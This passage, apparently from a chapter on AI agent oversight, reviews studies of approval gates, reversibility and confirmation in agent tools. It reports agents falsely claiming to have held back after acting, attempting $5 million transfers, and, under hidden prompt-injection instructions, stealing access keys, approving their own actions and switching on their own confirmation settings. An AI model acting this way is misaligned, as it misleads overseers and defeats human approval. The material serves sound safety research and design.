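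This is a problem for fixed labels but not for the definition. If each action has an exact inverse in the state where it happens, and nothing else changes, applying the inverses in reverse order restores the starting state. In the example, the deletion had no inverse once the period was zero. A check would catch this if it read the current setting instead of looking only at each tool's usual class.

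An agent's action is harder to undo when someone else has changed the state since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved copy, which erased the later edit in all eight cases. Merging the versions instead removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In a database test, dropping a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row that someone else had since added.

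Two actions that appear to have no effect, such as reading a customer's record and opening a web page, can together disclose data. If the agent puts the customer's address in the URL it requests, the site's owner receives it. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi therefore raise to R4 any call in the same session that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this rule on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action involved. Under their rule, the agent would have asked a person before that action in all 29, compared with 18 under a simpler rule of asking before every write. Their rule covered the 11 extra cases only because it treats web requests as a possible leak. The classes hardly changed the number of questions in the 1,209 runs without an attack, where the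 agent would have asked 1,904 times under their rule and 1,895 times under the simpler one. Waghmare and Sufi didn't run the agents again, so the results don't show what would have happened after a person answered.

Restoring many files can also take up much of the period in which deletions can be undone. Google estimates that its service restores about 10 million files an hour, so a billion files would take about four days. If that period is seven days, someone would have to notice the deletions and start restoring the files within about three days, even though each deletion alone is easy to undo.

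Small losses add up in a similar way. If the shop's agent books 100 unnecessary couriers, each cancellation scores 0.9, so POLAR's gate value is still 0.9, every booking passes, and the shop pays 100 cancellation fees. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a pre-approved budget for compensable actions, which would stop the agent once the fees reached the limit.

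## Asking for approval before an action that cannot be undone

When nobody can undo an effect, people have to prevent it. Someone watching a run can do this only if she notices the problem, decides what to do and halts the agent before the action passes its commit point:

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(halt) < t(commit).

Suppose an agent starts a deletion that takes 9 seconds, like the one at PocketOS. A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to notice it, 15 to decide and 5 to press stop would be 21 seconds too late. Even if the alarm and the stop were instant, she would still need 15 seconds to decide, which is longer than the deletion takes.

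An approval gate holds a deletion until a user decides, so if she takes 30 seconds to respond, the task is only delayed. A 48-hour undo window lets the deletion go ahead but gives her 48 hours to reverse it. This helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, whereas the gate protects the data even when nobody is watching, as long as the deletion stays blocked until she answers.

Stopping an agent late can still limit the damage when it repeats an action. If it deletes one email a second and someone stops it after 30 seconds, about 30 emails are lost but the rest of the inbox is saved.

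Holding every action for approval would make an agent useless, so developers have to decide how to select the actions that need it. They can leave the choice to the model or build it into the software around the model.

### When models choose to ask

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested how well models make this choice. Each of 156 short scenarios contains a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model has four possible responses:

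- act;
- ask for permission, because the action is clear but the user should approve it first;
- request a missing fact, such as which of two files with the same name the user means;
- refuse, for example because the action is harmful.

Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how costly a mistake would be, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleaned up. The agent proposes moving a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other.

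Three computer science students labelled every scenario independently, and at least two agreed on 149 of them. They agreed moderately on whether the agent should act at all (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.54). Ten models then judged each scenario five times. The same models were also given 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. In these tasks they no longer saw a proposed action, but they could always ask the user a question. The table compares the models with the students' majority labels and shows how often the models asked the user in the 48 tasks.

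| Model | Agreed with label | Acted when label said not to | Held back when label said act | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 25.3% | 23.5% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 40.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
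| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 43.8% | 22.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 41.5% | 22.3% | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 38.5% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Every model chose to ask for approval less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's judgments agreed with the students' most often, but when acting, it asked less often than every other model except GPT-OSS-20B. A company that chose a model by its judgments could therefore get one that rarely checks with the user.

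The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop, because the proposed action, the response format and any mention of permission all changed at once. Some of the drop may also be harmless, since an agent that chooses its own action may choose a milder one that needs no permission.

High agreement with the students doesn't show that a model responds to the right features. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for certain words. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of the scenarios, more than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. The size of this effect is uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

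The students' labels are only a rough guide to the correct answer. When the user hadn't requested an action, every model's willingness to take it fell by at least 78 points, while the students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Each student also agreed with the other two on only 74–80% of scenarios, so the best model's 73.4% may be close to the highest score these labels allow.

### Failures to hold back in AgentAbstain

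A wrong judgment matters more when the agent has real tools. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one version of each task, but in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask for clarification. These changes include missing details, contradictory instructions and actions with severe consequences. A program checks whether the agent made the critical tool call, and a judge model reads its final reply.

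The agents correctly handled 81% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59% of those where they should hold back. On the pairs with a high-stakes action, the models got both versions right 36% of the time on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 53%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lowest at 7%. There were at most 39 such pairs and each model ran each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

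In some of these failures, the agent seems to have recognised the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, it took the wrong action and then claimed to have held back. When the warning sign appeared during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned it, so better tools for gathering information would not have been enough to prevent them.

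Some of the worst outcomes were avoided only by chance. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each called a tool to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. The final balance would not have shown these attempts, so an evaluator has to record each attempted call as well as its effect.

The models were also no more careful when a task could change the environment. They correctly held back in 58.5% of these tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only involved getting information. The models date from May 2026 or earlier. Language models generated the tasks, but three human reviewers each rated at least 94% of a sample as well designed.

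### Scoring missed requests and needless requests

Liu and colleagues require an agent to handle both versions of a pair correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random choices can't score more than 25% on average. They do this because an agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score if the evaluation counted only missed requests, and counting only completed tasks would reward an agent that never asks.

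Agents with similar combined scores can still make different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but Gemini was correct in 90.5% of the tasks it should do and 65.4% of those it should not, while Opus was correct in 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively. Gemini's pattern may be better for a tool that formats reports, but a shop might prefer Opus's for a tool that pays refunds.

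The choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. If the person who answers always catches a wrong action, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

Suppose asking the supervisor for approval costs the shop $0.50 in staff time. If one in 1,000 refunds of $80 is wrong, asking prevents an average loss of $0.08, so it isn't worth it. If one in 1,000 emails discloses a customer's data, and each disclosure costs the shop $5,000, asking prevents an average loss of $5, so it is worth it.

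### Magentic-UI's action guard

Developers don't have to rely on the agent to ask. Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft in which several agents browse the web, write code and handle files for a user. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, explain, every action passes through a guard before it runs. Developers give each kind of action one of three labels:

- always irreversible, such as uploading a file, for which the guard asks the user;
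- never irreversible, such as scrolling a page, which the guard lets through;
- possibly irreversible, such as clicking a button, which the guard passes to a judge model.

The judge is useful because a fixed label can't distinguish a click that opens a menu from one that places an order. It takes the proposed action and the history of the run as input, and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the action needs a person's approval. Its instructions are to consider factors such as privacy, effects on other people and how hard the action is to undo, and to require approval when unsure. The fixed labels save the time and cost of a model call in obvious cases, but if a developer wrongly labels an action "never irreversible", the judge doesn't check it.

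Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 24 attacks, including phishing pages, direct requests for private files and instructions hidden in websites. None succeeded with the default settings, which also included approval of the agent's plan, a browser without the user's logins, and sandboxing, which isolates the agents from the user's computer. In one test, the agent printed its environment variables without asking. These often contain access keys, and the only reason none leaked was that the sandbox contained none.

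The test therefore supports using several protections together, but it doesn't show how often the judge misses a dangerous action or asks about a harmless one. With the protections off, hidden instructions led the agent to steal access keys and, in one case, to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. An approval gate therefore works only to the extent that the agent is prevented from operating it.

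### When each side leaves the question to the other

When a tool is connected through MCP, its developer is often not the developer of the application that uses it. The application, called the host, runs the model and forwards its calls to a server, which provides the tools. The host can ask the user for confirmation before it forwards a call. The server can also ask, by sending the host a question to show the user. MCP calls this elicitation, and some hosts don't support it.

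In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured what both sides do by default. They took the 200 most popular eligible code repositories and 800 random others from the official MCP registry. A program searched these for tools that might be destructive, meaning they could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models then classified a sample of 366 tools, with a third resolving disagreements, and 269 were classified as destructive. Two people checked 60 of the classifications and agreed on the type of confirmation for 58.

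The researchers also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and found that their program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. After correcting for this, they estimated the following shares:

| Confirmation by the server | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| None, and no label marking the tool as destructive | 70% |
| None, but the tool has such a label | 20% |
| A confirmation setting that the model can fill in itself | 8.9% |
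| A question to the user, but the tool runs if the host can't show it | 0.2% |
| No action without a person's answer | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% interval 82–95%). Without the correction, the figure would be at most 72%, because 28% of the tools that the program found had a setting that the model can fill in. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on the 40 repositories, although leaving out any one of them changed it by only a few points.

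A confirmation setting gives little protection if the model can switch it on itself. Yao and colleagues tested five inexpensive models by hiding an instruction in a tool's output that told the model to delete an extra note. Even when the instruction didn't mention the confirmation setting, the models switched it on and deleted the note in 127 of the 169 deletions they attempted.

Among 41 popular open-source hosts, 32 had no approval step by default. These were 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 toolkits for building agents. Seven hosts asked before ordinary calls, one used the tool's labels to decide whether to ask, and one used a model to decide. Across all pairs of a destructive tool and one of the 25 applications, the call would run without any approval in 60.7%. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5%. These percentages count pairs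 of software, so they don't show how often users are exposed.

Some developers say they expect the other side to ask for approval. According to its notes, one server skips its own confirmation because the applications that use it already check destructive calls. The toolkits, in turn, leave approval to the people who build applications with them. Suppose the shop's refund server sends a question for the supervisor, but the host can't show it. The server issues the refund anyway because its developer assumed that such a host would ask by itself, while the host's developer assumed that the server would ask. This is an interaction failure because both programs work as designed, yet nobody has approved the refund.

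Changing only one side has costs, as Yao and colleagues calculated for the 25 applications:

| Default | Destructive call runs without approval | Server refuses the call | User has to approve a harmless call |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows the servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool's label says it is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
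| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Showing the servers' questions helps little because few servers send any. Making the tools refuse would block most calls, including some that the user had already approved in the host, because the server has no record of that approval. The researchers suggest that MCP should let a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that servers need to refuse calls only when nobody has been asked. Changing the hosts' defaults would help most, but users would also have to approve most harmless calls. The 5.4% figure is too low because it leaves out the destructive tools that the program missed.

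### Whether people read what they approve

The main objection to approval gates is that people who receive many requests stop reading them. If the reviewer catches a wrong action with probability q, asking is worthwhile only when

p × q × L > c.

In the email example, each question prevented an average loss of $5 when the supervisor caught every mistake. If she catches only one in 20, each question prevents an average loss of only $0.25, less than the $0.50 it costs. The approval step might then do harm, because the shop could mistake her click for a real check.

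There is some evidence that people find approvals excessive, but we can learn little about q from it. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each, with three tasks running at once. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three objected to having to approve plan changes they had requested themselves. Others found the number of requests about right or wanted more, and several wanted to approve payments.

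One participant noticed that the agent was looking up ticket prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. The same person felt confident leaving tasks running in the background because the system seemed to have many safeguards. This suggests that visible safeguards can make people less watchful, but one person in a short session is weak evidence. The researchers didn't measure how often participants approved something they should have rejected. Yao and colleagues likewise recorded whether a person has to decide, but not whether that person reads the request.

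The approval rate alone wouldn't show whether the supervisor reviews requests carefully. If 10 of 1,000 requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.0% and one who reads nothing approves 100%. A better test is to mix in wrong requests that have no effect if approved. If the shop plants 20 and the supervisor rejects 12, she catches an estimated 60% of wrong requests, with a 95% interval of 39–78%. The shop can then see whether this rate falls as the number of requests grows.

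Several changes could reduce the number of requests or make them easier to answer:

- Write down when the agent must ask. In Pochampally's tests, three models that received an explicit rule made the right choice in 97–100% of cases, and all six of their errors were needless questions. The cases were simple, so real policies may be harder to apply.
- Ask questions that "yes" can answer. After a simple request for permission, a fixed "yes" led the agent to act in 117 of 120 cases. When the question was about timing, it did so in only a third of cases.
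- Let people change an action as well as accept or reject it, which four of Magentic-UI's participants requested.
- Combine several questions in one interruption, which two participants preferred.

These results concern agents' behaviour and users' preferences. They don't show that people would read the remaining requests more carefully, so a company that adopts these changes should repeat the test with planted requests.

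In an approval request, the harness should display the recipient and the text from the actual tool call, because the model's own summary may be false. For the stray email, it should also show the address in the buyer's account, so that the supervisor can compare the two addresses.

### How much checking an action needs

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes three factors for deciding how closely to monitor an agent. Stakes are how serious a failure's consequences would be, and access to sensitive personal data counts as high stakes. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct the failure. Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing and combining tools freely or keeping memory between sessions. An agent that follows a fixed procedure has fewer ways to fail than one that can run any command.

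Higher stakes raise the loss L, and a good way to undo the action lowers it. Wider affordances tend to raise p, because the agent can do more things that nobody planned for. The shop can therefore reduce the need for approval by changing the tools. If the refund function can refund only the original card, and only up to the order's price, many wrong refunds become impossible and the supervisor doesn't have to check for them.

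| Action in the shop | Stakes | Reversibility | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting an order on hold | Low | Easy to undo | Record it and let it run |
| Refunding $80 to the original card | Moderate | Hard to recover if wrong | Automatic check of the order, with a limit on total refunds |
| Emailing a customer's data | High | Irreversible | Automatic check of the recipient, with approval if it differs from the account |
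| Running any command on the order database | High | Depends on the command | Block it, or require approval with a tested backup |

Partnership on AI treats sending any communication as irreversible, but this doesn't mean a person has to approve every email. It recommends several layers of control and warns that badly adjusted monitoring can overwhelm its operators. If the shop sends 10,000 confirmation emails a month and the supervisor spends 30 seconds reviewing each, she needs about 83 hours a month. If 10 of them have the wrong recipient, she has to find an average of one mistake in every 1,000 emails.

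Suppose the automatic recipient check holds only the 100 emails whose recipient address doesn't match the customer's account. Most of these may be legitimate, because some customers ask for the confirmation to be sent to their work address. The supervisor now needs 50 minutes a month to review them, and one request in ten is wrong, so she has more reason to read each one.
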